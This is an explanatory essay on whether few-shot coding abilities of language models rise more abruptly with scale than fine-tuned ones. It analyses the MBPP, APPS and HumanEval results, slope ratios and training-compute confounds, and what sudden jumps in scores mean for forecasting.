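# Do the few-shot abilities of large language models appear more abruptly with scale than fine-tuned ones, and what do sudden jumps imply for forecasting?

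## Prompting, fine-tuning and what "abrupt" can mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of general text to predict text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. There are two main ways to get a trained model to do a particular job, such as writing short computer programs. Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples into the input. Fine-tuning means training the network further on examples of the job. Larger networks usually do better either way, but few-shot and fine-tuned performance may not improve at the same pace or with the same regularity.

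### Pretraining and scaling laws

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. At each position in the training text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which set the strength of its internal connections. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it as about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

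Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens, so lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and it is measured in nats. At a loss of 2.3 nats, the model gives the correct token a probability of about one in ten, as a geometric average. At 2.0 nats, that probability is between one in seven and one in eight.

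What made large models an attractive investment is how regularly this number falls. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as neither data nor training time ran short, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.4 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 2.0 for one with 10 billion. The group found similar laws for data and for compute. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, and they are straight lines when both axes of a plot are logarithmic. Newer versions add a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the form $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where C can stand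 for size, data or compute. The exponent α tends to be small for language models, so multiplying compute by a large factor lowers the loss only modestly.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task reflects only a small part of it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared loss to seasonal average temperatures, which are predictable, and performance on a single task to the temperature on a particular day, which is much less so. Researchers disagree about how closely task performance follows loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that accuracy on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, varies less predictably with scale than loss does. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of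 Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

### One task, given two ways

Here is a small coding task, in the format that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, used for their tests at Google. It has a one-sentence request and three checks:

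```
Write a Python function to find the smallest number in a list.
assert smallest([4, 2, 9]) == 2
assert smallest([7]) == 7
assert smallest([0, -3, 5]) == -3
```

An assert line stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false, so a computer can mark the answer.

In few-shot prompting, the tester puts several other problems before this one, each with its request, its checks and a finished function that passes them. The model continues the text after the last request, and that continuation is its answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's input. They called prompting with a single example one-shot and prompting with only an instruction zero-shot.

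Fine-tuning uses the same sort of solved problems as training data. An algorithm changes the model's weights in steps, making the tokens of each correct function more probable after its request. Austin and colleagues used only 374 problems and 100 steps, whereas Brown and colleagues put the usual range at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The tester then gives the new request to the fine-tuned model, which no longer needs worked examples in the prompt.

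This difference gives some reason to expect differently shaped curves. To score well with few-shot prompting, a model must be able to write the function and to work out from a handful of examples what sort of text should come next. Fine-tuning supplies much of the second ability. Brown and colleagues found that, averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, and they took this as a sign that larger models make better use of examples. But they did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their results don't show how prompting compares with fine-tuning.

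### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Saying that few-shot abilities emerge more abruptly can mean that their scores start rising at a larger scale, rise more steeply, scatter more widely around their trend, or are harder to predict from smaller models' results. People often conflate these meanings. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that even the usual definition of an emergent ability, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), combines two ideas by requiring the gain to be both unpredictable and large.

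The four need not occur together. The scores below are invented percentages of problems solved on four imaginary tasks where chance level is zero.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Steady | Late | Steep | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 44 | 34 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 32 |
| 16 | 50 | 20 | 84 | 56 |

Late's emergence point, the scale at which scores first leave chance level, is somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters. After that it gains 10 points per doubling, the same as Steady, so it starts later but isn't steeper. Steep gains 20 points per doubling from the first step. Scattered has the same best-fitting line as Steady, but its scores lie 4 to 8 points off that line.

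Suppose a forecaster sees only the three smallest models and extends a straight line to 16 billion. The forecasts for Steady and Steep are exactly right. For Scattered, the forecast is about 48 and the result is 56. The largest error is on Late, the task with the lowest final score, where the forecast is zero and the result is 20. Steepness alone did not make the forecast worse. Predictability also depends on what the forecaster knows, because someone who knew from another source where Late's score starts to rise could have forecast it correctly.

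Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, have a formula that keeps the start of a rise apart from its steepness. They put pretraining loss L on the axis in place of size and fit a hinge:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

B is the floor, E is the loss at which the score starts to climb, and A is the slope from there on. Two methods of using a model can differ in E, in A or in both.

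Many published experiments have too few models for such a fit, but a cruder measure, the slope ratio, is useful for them. It is the gain per doubling of model size over the last step, divided by the gain per doubling over all the sizes before it. In Late, the last step, from 8 to 16 billion parameters, is one doubling and adds 10 points. The three doublings from 1 to 8 billion add 10 points in total, or about 3.3 per doubling, so the slope ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the last step continued at the earlier pace, and a higher ratio means that the curve bent upwards at the end.

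The slope ratio is easy to misread. Steady and Steep both have a ratio of 1, though Steep climbs twice as fast, because the ratio measures only the change in slope. Scattered has the highest ratio of the four, 4.5, although its trend has no bend, because its second-largest model happened to score low and its largest happened to score high. And if the smaller models gain almost nothing, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio can take nearly any value. A high slope ratio from a single series of models is therefore a reason to look for repeat runs before concluding that the trend bends.

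BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, came with two older measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives their formulas. Both take the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the lowest belongs to the larger model. "Linearity" divides this difference by the square root of the mean squared step, where a step is the change in score between models adjacent in size. "Breakthroughness" uses the median squared step instead of the mean. When one leap accounts for most of the gain, the median step is tiny, so breakthroughness is very high. Neither formula accounts for how far apart the models are in size, which is a drawback when the gaps are uneven.

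### Axes and gaps

Some of the suddenness in published plots comes from how they are drawn. The size axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same width. Suppose a score grows in proportion to the number of parameters, from 2% at 1 billion to 4, 8, 16 and 32% at 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion. This is a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it stays low and then rises steeply, with a slope ratio of 3.4. Steady is straight on the logarithmic axis and flattens out on the ordinary one.

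In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, one of the researchers behind the 2022 definition of emergence, answers the complaint that the logarithmic axis creates the apparent jumps. He redrew one of the original plots on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural default because developers multiply model sizes instead of adding to them, as with Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That defence seems fair, but it means that "abrupt" on such a plot is shorthand for abrupt per doubling of model size.

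Gaps between the tested sizes are the more serious problem. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that most openly available model families come in only three to five sizes. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look like a break. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, but the two largest have 13 and 175 billion parameters, almost four doublings apart. A 56-point rise in score between them would fit either a steady climb of about 15 points per doubling or a flat score up to 100 billion parameters followed by a jump. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) accordingly limits its conclusions to the model sizes it tested.

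Wei accepts that the rise might well turn out smooth with enough model sizes in between, but replies that this would not have helped anyone who had seen only the flat part. That is a good reason to call the rise hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the rise is steep.

Plotting performance against pretraining loss eases the shortage of data points, because developers save copies of a model during training and each copy has its own loss. A single training run can therefore supply a whole series of points. Snell and colleagues built their curves this way from models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method assumes that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities whatever their size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, this holds as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

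### The question

Do few-shot scores rise more abruptly with scale than fine-tuned scores, in which of the four senses, and what should a forecaster make of a jump? The suspicion that they do goes back to the code-writing tests by Austin and colleagues, which Ganguli and colleagues then used as an example of abrupt gain. The question matters because a developer can estimate a planned model's loss with some confidence and may still not know what the model will be able to do. According to Snell and colleagues, the people who need to know include developers choosing an architecture or training data, investors, and policymakers who want time to prepare for dangerous abilities. If fine-tuned small models improve earlier or more evenly than prompted ones, they might give some warning of what larger models will be able to do when prompted. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*,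 Steinhardt (2021) worried that an ability such as hacking could appear too quickly for anyone to respond.

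## The code-synthesis experiment behind the claim

Austin and colleagues ran their code-writing tests on a family of Google language models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, first with few-shot prompting and then after fine-tuning. Later models have long since beaten these scores, so only the shape of the curves plotting score against model size is still of interest.

### The problems, the models and the scoring

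The main benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), was a new collection of 974 problems in the format of the smallest-number task above. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote the problems and solutions. The median solution has five lines. The researchers set aside 10 problems as worked examples for prompts, 374 for fine-tuning, 500 for testing and 90 for validation.

The models' pretraining text came from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. The researchers added no source-code files and gave the models no special training in programming. Tutorials and question-and-answer sites containing code supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.7%.

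These models were almost certainly the ones Google later presented as LaMDA, a family built for conversation. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports the same numbers of pretraining documents and tokens, and the same 137 billion parameters for the largest model. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the MBPP study, says that its models correspond to the ones in that study, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* identifies the models in *Show Your Work* as LaMDA. The match matters because the LaMDA papers give training details that bear on the shape of the curves.

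A model can give different answers to the same request because a sampling program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. At a temperature setting of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks other tokens more often. Austin and colleagues drew 80 answers to each test problem at temperature 0.5 and tested them all against the three checks.

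They then computed two scores. The any-sample score is the share of problems that at least one of the 80 answers solved. The per-sample score is the share of all answers that were correct. On 500 problems a model produces 40,000 answers, so if it solved 300 problems with 8 correct answers each, its any-sample score would be 60% and its per-sample score 6%. The any-sample score suits a user who can automatically test the answers and discard the failures. The per-sample score is closer to what a user gets by accepting the first answer without checking it.

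A program can pass all three checks and still be wrong. When the researchers wrote harder checks for 50 of the test problems, the share with a passing answer fell from 66% to 58%, so about one "solved" problem in eight was not really solved. The true scores are therefore lower than the reported ones, but the shape of a scaling curve would change only if the lenient checks helped some model sizes more than others.

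The second benchmark, MathQA-Python, consists of 23,914 mathematical word problems with solutions that the group translated into Python. Its problem descriptions are more complicated than those in MBPP, but its programs are simpler, mostly one calculation after another. The largest model solved 33.4% of the test problems with four worked examples in the prompt and 83.8% after fine-tuning, a gain of about 50 points, compared with about 10 on MBPP. Much of this difference is probably due to training data, since the fine-tuning set had 19,209 problems, 51 times as many as for MBPP. The researchers also trained for longer. The gap between a model's prompted and fine-tuned performance therefore depends on how much fine-tuning it receives.

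### Two scores with opposite verdicts

The share of MBPP problems solved by at least one sample rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of levelling off, and reached 59.6% for the largest prompted model. Fine-tuning added about 10 percentage points for most model sizes.

The per-sample score also rose with model size, but Austin and colleagues found it less predictable. Fine-tuning tended to raise it, but the gain varied much more from one size to the next.

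The researchers also looked at the same answers problem by problem. For each model, they sorted the problems from most to least reliably solved and plotted the share of correct answers for each. The area under this curve is the model's per-sample score. The gaps between the curves for different model sizes were fairly uniform among the fine-tuned models. They were uneven among the prompted models, and the researchers called these results noisy.

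That remark is the first statement of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. It is modest because it concerns only scatter in the results, not a later or steeper rise.

### The step from 68 to 137 billion parameters

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger claim from the same plot. They used it as one of three examples of abrupt gain, alongside results on arithmetic and exam questions. They noted that the per-sample score rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled from 68 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous two orders of magnitude in size.

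Their figures imply a slope ratio of at least 9. Going from 244 million to 68 billion parameters takes about eight doublings. Together these added at most 6 points, the gain if the smallest model scored zero, or about 0.7 points per doubling. The final doubling, beyond 68 billion, added 7 points.

Performance rises steeply at the top of the range, but it began rising earlier. Random text almost never passes three checks, so chance level on MBPP is practically zero, and a model that gets 6% of its answers right is already above chance. If emergence means a long stay near chance followed by a rise, this is a weak example of it.

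Ganguli and colleagues did not compare prompting with fine-tuning here, and the evidence for that comparison comes from an exception in the any-sample plot. Fine-tuning added about 10 points over prompting for most model sizes, but almost nothing at 137 billion parameters.

The importance of this exception is easiest to see in symbols. Let P be the prompted score, F the fine-tuned score and G the gap between them, F − P. From one model size to the next, the changes obey

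$$\Delta P = \Delta F - \Delta G$$

While the gap stays at 10 points, ΔG is zero and the two curves rise in parallel, so neither is more abrupt. If the gap closes from 10 points to zero in the last doubling, ΔG is −10, and the prompted score must gain 10 points more than the fine-tuned score on that step. The prompted curve therefore ends more steeply exactly when the benefit of fine-tuning disappears. Without this catch-up, the experiment would give no reason to think that the average prompted curve has a different shape from the fine-tuned one.

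But a gap can close because the prompted model improved abruptly or because the fine-tuned model improved less than expected, and the any-sample plot fits the second explanation better. If the prompted scores follow a straight line up to the largest model, as Austin and colleagues describe, then the largest prompted model scores about as expected from the smaller ones. The largest fine-tuned model falls about 10 points below its trend.

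It isn't clear why it would. Perhaps 374 problems and 100 training steps were too little to teach the largest model anything that a good prompt did not already supply. But the same problems helped smaller models, and one would expect a larger model to make better use of a small training set. The largest model also had room to improve. When the researchers fine-tuned it on another task, predicting the output of a given program, its score for writing programs rose from about 59% to about 63%. The remaining explanation is chance, which is hard to rule out because the exception is one pair of scores at one model size.

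### A worked example with three models

A side experiment gives exact numbers for three of the prompted models. The researchers had found ambiguous requests and odd function formats in MBPP and corrected a subset of the problems by hand. They then gave the models 100 problems in both the original and the edited wording.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Any-sample, original | Per-sample, original | Any-sample, edited | Per-sample, edited |
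|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 4.46% | 45% | 7.36% |
| 68 | 48% | 8.02% | 61% | 12.95% |
| 137 | 63% | 20.78% | 79% | 31.85% |

The step from 8 to 68 billion parameters is 3.09 doublings, and the step from 68 to 137 billion is 1.01. For the per-sample score on the original wording, the slope ratio is therefore

$$\frac{(20.78 - 8.02)/1.01}{(8.02 - 4.46)/3.09} \approx \frac{12.6}{1.15} \approx 11$$

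The last doubling added about eleven times as many points as the average earlier doubling. On the any-sample score, it added 14.8 points, compared with an average of 4.2 for the earlier doublings, a ratio of about 3.5.

Percentages exaggerate the bend, because a score near zero has little room to move. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the three per-sample scores become −3.06, −2.44 and −1.34, and the slope ratio falls to about 5. About half of the original ratio comes from the choice of scale, but the remaining bend is still pronounced.

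Extrapolating from the two smaller models alone would have given a forecast per-sample score of about 9% for the largest model, less than half the actual 21%. The any-sample score was supposed to be predictable, but on these 100 problems it also exceeded its forecast, reaching 63% instead of 52%.

The slope ratios with the edited wording, 10 and 3.4, are almost identical to those with the original wording, so it is less likely that a few badly worded requests produced the bend. This is not independent confirmation, however, because both versions use the same models and underlying problems.

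The side experiment used only prompting, so there is no fine-tuned ratio to compare with the 11, and fine-tuned models might have shown a similar bend. Also, with only three models, a weak middle one could be enough to produce the high slope ratio, as in the invented Scattered series. The 68-billion-parameter model had an any-sample score of 48% and a per-sample score of 8%, while a straight line from the 8-billion to the 137-billion model would put it at 56% and 17%.

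### What eighty attempts do to a curve

The two scores come from the same answers, so their different shapes must come from the way each one adds the answers up. Suppose a single answer to some problem is correct with probability p. All 80 answers fail with probability (1 − p)⁸⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^{80}$$

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that at least one of 80 is correct |
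|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

Movement in the any-sample score depends almost entirely on changes in problems that the model has near a 1% chance of solving with a single sample. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 1% adds more than 47 points to a problem's expected contribution to the any-sample score, but only 0.9 points to its per-sample contribution. Raising it from 5% to 50% adds less than 2 points to the any-sample contribution and 45 to the per-sample one.

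If all problems were equally hard for the 8-billion model, each with a 4.46% chance per answer, the formula would give an any-sample score of 97% over 80 attempts. The same assumption would give 99.9% for the 68-billion model. The actual scores were 35% and 48%, so the problems must have varied widely in difficulty. The smaller models had almost no chance on most problems but succeeded quite often on a minority. Austin and colleagues also found many problems in between, where only one or two of the 80 answers were correct.

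This unevenness keeps the any-sample score from saturating. As models grow, a few problems at a time become solvable, and each raises the score mainly while the chance of solving it in a single sample is passing through about 1%. If the model sizes at which this happens are spread evenly on a log scale, the score rises in a straight line on that scale. The per-sample score depends far more on the later stage, when models go from solving a problem occasionally to solving it most of the time.

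The table of 100 problems lets us roughly separate the two effects. Unsolved problems contribute no correct answers, so the per-sample score equals the any-sample score times the average share of correct answers on the solved problems. On the original wording, that average was 12.7% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 16.7% for the one with 68 billion and 33.0% for the one with 137 billion.

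Between 8 and 68 billion parameters, the number of solved problems grew by a factor of 1.37 and the average success rate on them by 1.31. Between 68 and 137 billion, the number of solved problems grew by a factor of 1.31 and the success rate by 1.97. Most of the per-sample jump in that last step therefore came from greater reliability. A user who could test 80 answers per problem would have found that the 137-billion model solved about a third more problems than the 68-billion one, while a user who took a single answer would have found it correct 2.6 times as often. The improvement therefore looks more abrupt when judged by single answers.

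### The influence of the prompt

A prompted score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and on MBPP the prompt mattered a lot. Austin and colleagues tested the 137-billion-parameter model with 15 randomly chosen sets of prompt examples. It solved about 1% of the test problems with the worst set and 60% with the best, and the other results were spread widely in between. By comparison, the seventeenfold increase in model size in the worked example above raised the any-sample score by 28 points.

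The poor prompts often led to long, repetitive answers that overran the 512-token limit, and doubling the limit did not fix the problem. Short prompts with compact examples that used external libraries did best. Failed answers also tended to borrow features of the examples, such as a particular data structure, so a low score could mean that the prompt had misled the model rather than that the model couldn't write the program. Even the best prompt did not show everything the model could do. With another prompt, the model solved 19 problems that it failed with the best one, and counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any of the 15 prompts raised the score from 59.6% to 66.4%.

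The headline score of 59.6% comes from the best of these prompts, which may exaggerate the jump. That prompt was chosen for how well it worked on the largest model, and it may not suit smaller models equally well. If the researchers used it at every size, the choice would raise the largest model's few-shot score relative to those of the smaller models. Fine-tuned models need no worked examples, so their scores would not be affected. How much of the catch-up this explains is unknown without a comparable search for good prompts at each size.

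The checks in the prompt had a smaller effect. With all three assert lines in the request, 16.77% of the largest model's answers were correct. When the request gave only the function's name instead, 10.23% were correct. That 6.5-point difference is nearly as large as the jump that Ganguli and colleagues cited. Going from one assert line to three made little difference, which suggests that the lines helped mainly by showing the expected format.

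Published scores for apparently the same 137-billion model vary accordingly. Ganguli and colleagues report 13%, Austin and colleagues report 16.77% in their table on assert lines, and *LLaMA* (2023), which presents a later family of models, reports 14.8% for LaMDA. Scores for other models vary too. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a study of code-writing tests in many programming languages, reports 15.5% on MBPP for a model called InCoder, whose developers had reported 19.4%. The two tests used different prompt formats, and the developers used one answer per problem while the later test used 200. A 7-point difference between two models is meaningful if the same people tested both in the same way, but it is weaker evidence of either model's general ability.

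### One model of each size, and a hundred problems

The size of the test also limits precision. If the 100 problems in the worked example are a random draw from all problems of this kind, each any-sample score has a standard error of about 5 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves, because all three were tested on the same problems. Still, a 68-billion-parameter model that falls 8 points below the line is not far outside what chance could produce.

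The selection of problems is unlikely, however, to explain all of the per-sample jump from 8% to 21%, a gain of nearly 13 points. The standard errors of these scores depend on how much the problems vary in difficulty, but with 100 problems they cannot be much more than 3 and 4 points, respectively.

Sampling also adds some noise. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 80 attempts 45% of the time. In the edited set of 100 problems, 29 had no edits, so they show this noise directly. Each model solved between two and five of these 29 in one round of testing but not the other. Such flips largely cancel out in a total. On the full set of 500 problems, retesting the largest model changed the any-sample score by less than a point.

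More problems and more samples would reduce these errors, but they would not show whether another 137-billion model, trained the same way from a different random start, would also have scored 21%. There was apparently only one training run at each size. Thoppilan and colleagues report that the largest model took almost 58 days to train on 1,024 specialised chips, which explains why nobody repeated it. The calculations above therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which could affect the 68-billion model as easily as the 137-billion one.

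### Size was not the only thing that changed

An axis that shows only the number of parameters suggests that the models were otherwise alike. They weren't. Thoppilan and colleagues list 521,000 training steps for the 8-billion LaMDA model and 3 million for the 137-billion model, with the same number of tokens per step. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives figures for the whole family:

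| LaMDA model (billion parameters) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 132 | 6.78 × 10²¹ |
| 29 | 132 | 2.30 × 10²² |
| 69 | 292 | 1.20 × 10²³ |
| 137 | 674 | 5.54 × 10²³ |

Every model from 453 million to 29 billion parameters was trained on between 132 and 150 billion tokens. The 69-billion model was trained on about twice as many, and the 137-billion model on more than twice as many as the 69-billion model. This extra training came at exactly the model sizes where the per-sample curve turns upwards. The final doubling of model size therefore increased compute 4.6-fold, or by 2.2 doublings.

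If these are the models that Austin and colleagues tested, the worked example needs correcting. The slope ratio of the per-sample score drops from 11 to 6.7 when measured per doubling of compute instead of model size, or from about 5 to 3.3 in log-odds. For the any-sample score, it drops from 3.5 to 2.2. The curve still bends upwards, but part of the apparent jump came from longer training and would have looked like an ordinary gain on a different axis.

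The correction may be incomplete because compute is only a rough measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. The 69-billion-parameter model had about 4.2 training tokens per parameter, the fewest of any model in the table, compared with 15 for the 8.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have been weak for its compute, which would fit the possibility that the middle point was low. Pretraining loss would be a better axis because it reflects both model size and length of training.

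Later results on MBPP confirm how much training matters apart from size. *LLaMA* reports that its models with 13 billion or more parameters beat the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, though neither family was trained specifically for code. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (2022) reported an any-sample score of 86.0%, again with 80 attempts, for a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM further trained on Python. A 540-billion-parameter version with about one-seventh as much Python training had scored 80.8%.

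## Whether other code benchmarks show the same pattern

Two other code benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval, appeared in 2021. Fine-tuning has a large advantage on APPS, but too few prompted models were tested to show how their scores change with scale. HumanEval has scores for many model sizes, and most of them rise evenly with scale even though the models were only prompted.

### APPS: one prompted model against three fine-tuned ones

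In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and kept half for testing. The problems range from introductory exercises to competition tasks, and their descriptions average 293 words. Each problem has about 21 test cases, and a program must pass all of them to count as a solution.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on the training half. They prompted a fourth, GPT-3, with two worked examples. These are the results on the 1,000 introductory test problems:

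| Model | Parameters (billions) | Method | Problems solved | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | Fine-tuned | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | Fine-tuned | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | Fine-tuned | 3.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | Few-shot | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The smallest fine-tuned model solved five times as many problems as a prompted model more than a thousand times its size. But the comparison includes only one prompted model, so we can't tell from it whether prompted scores rise late, steeply or unevenly with scale.

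The models differed in training data as well as method. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained GPT-2 further on 30 gigabytes of Python code before fine-tuning it, and GPT-Neo's pretraining data included code from GitHub. About 59% of GPT-3's introductory answers contained syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. In some cases, bad formatting broke code that would otherwise have worked. Part of GPT-3's deficit was therefore in formatting, which fine-tuning teaches easily.

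The slope ratio for the fine-tuned scores is misleading. It is about 40, compared with 11 for the prompted models in the MBPP worked example, which would make the fine-tuned curve the more abrupt one. But the two GPT-2 models differ by only three problems out of 1,000, so the divisor is mostly noise, and the last step, to GPT-Neo, changes the model family as well as the size. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo may have done better because of its size, its architecture or the larger amount of code in its training data. On the harder interview-level problems, GPT-Neo scored slightly below the larger GPT-2.

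Later results on APPS suggest that training on code is a major factor. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained extensively on code. They did not fine-tune it on APPS, and gave it only one sample input and output as a formatting hint. With one attempt per problem, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, about 20 times GPT-3's share and slightly more than the fine-tuned GPT-Neo. It did worse than GPT-Neo on interview problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that a fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters beat GPT-Neo at every difficulty level, so fine-tuned performance also depends on the model family.

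### Codex and CodeGen on HumanEval

Chen and colleagues made Codex by training GPT models on another 100 billion tokens from 159 gigabytes of Python files on GitHub. They call this fine-tuning, but it lies between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on a task. Most of the files are not examples of the test task. They include classes, scripts and configuration files, and only some contain a description followed by a matching function. At test time, the model must still infer from the prompt what to write.

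HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems. Each prompt gives a function's first line and a description of what it should do, often with sample inputs and outputs, and the model writes the rest. The prompt includes no worked examples from other problems, so this is zero-shot prompting.

Codex's loss on unseen code followed a power law in model size, falling by about 9% with each doubling. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) also found the loss of code models highly predictable. More surprisingly, given the MBPP results, Codex's per-sample score also rose regularly, from 2.0% at 12 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion. After the first increase in model size, each doubling added between 2.5 and 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues describe the curve as a smooth S-shape in the logarithm of model size.

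Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CODEGEN*, trained another family of models at the software company Salesforce. They trained four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, in three stages, which helps to separate the effect of code training from that of size. The first stage (NL) used the Pile, a mostly English text collection with about 8% code. The second (Multi) added code in six programming languages, and the third (Mono) added more Python. The slope ratios below come from the published HumanEval scores, with 100 answers per problem for the any-sample score. GPT-Neo, like CodeGen-NL, was trained on the Pile.

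| Series | Largest model (billion parameters) | Its per-sample score | Slope ratio, per-sample | Slope ratio, any-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 6.4% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CodeGen-NL | 16.1 | 14.2% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 16.1 | 18.3% | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 | 29.3% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 12 | 28.8% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

None of the five series bends upwards much at the end, whereas the MBPP ratio was still 6.7 after correcting for training compute. All these models are smaller than the 68-billion-parameter model where the MBPP curve turned upwards, so a bend at larger sizes is still possible. But they cover the same range of scores. On the 100 MBPP problems, the per-sample score rose from 8% to 21% in one doubling, while Codex took almost five doublings to cover that range on HumanEval.

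Prompting alone therefore doesn't make a per-sample curve jump. One likely reason for the difference is that every Codex model was trained on the same amount of code, whereas the largest models in the MBPP experiment apparently had far more training than the smaller ones. The amount of code may also matter, since code made up about 8% of the Pile but only 0.7% of the MBPP models' pretraining data.

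CodeGen-Multi's per-sample score barely rose with scale, from 18.2% at 6.1 billion parameters to 18.3% at 16.1 billion, although the earlier trend pointed to about 22%. Further training on Python raised the 16.1-billion model to 29.3%, again ahead of the smaller models. A single model can therefore fall several points off the trend even after heavy code training.

Code training clearly lowered the model size at which scores rise above near zero. GPT models without it scored close to zero at every size up to 12 billion parameters, while the 12-million-parameter Codex already solved 2% of the problems, a difference in size of at least a thousandfold. These data don't show how steeply scores would have risen at larger sizes without code training.

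Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the one on MBPP. They fine-tuned Codex on standalone functions in HumanEval's format, taken from programming contests and open-source projects. The resulting models, called Codex-S, beat the original Codex models by an average of 6.5 points on the per-sample score and 15.1 points on the any-sample score. The largest model gained about 9 points on the per-sample score but only about 5 on the any-sample score, which rose from 72% to 77.5%.

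The any-sample gap narrowed at the largest size, as it did on MBPP. It narrowed because the fine-tuned curve flattened, which is hard to avoid once a score approaches 100%. The prompted curve's last step was slightly less steep than the average before it. MBPP's fine-tuned scores were further from 100%, but in both the MBPP and Codex results the gap narrowed without a jump in the prompted score.

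### A direct search for jumps

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* replaces visual inspection of curves with a fixed rule, called EmergentEval. The researchers applied it to the four CodeGen-Multi models on three tasks: fixing bugs in Java, translating Java into C#, and writing the short messages with which programmers describe a change. The procedure has four steps:

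1. Prompt each model with the same 100 test cases.
2. Score the answers from 0 to 1. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference, while BLEU and CodeBLEU give partial credit for overlap with it.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores against the number of parameters, on an ordinary axis.
4. Calculate the typical distance of the four scores from the line, and report emergence if it exceeds 0.10.

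The researchers chose the threshold in advance by inventing smooth and abrupt curves and picking a value that roughly separated them. They measured distance as both a mean absolute error and a root mean square.

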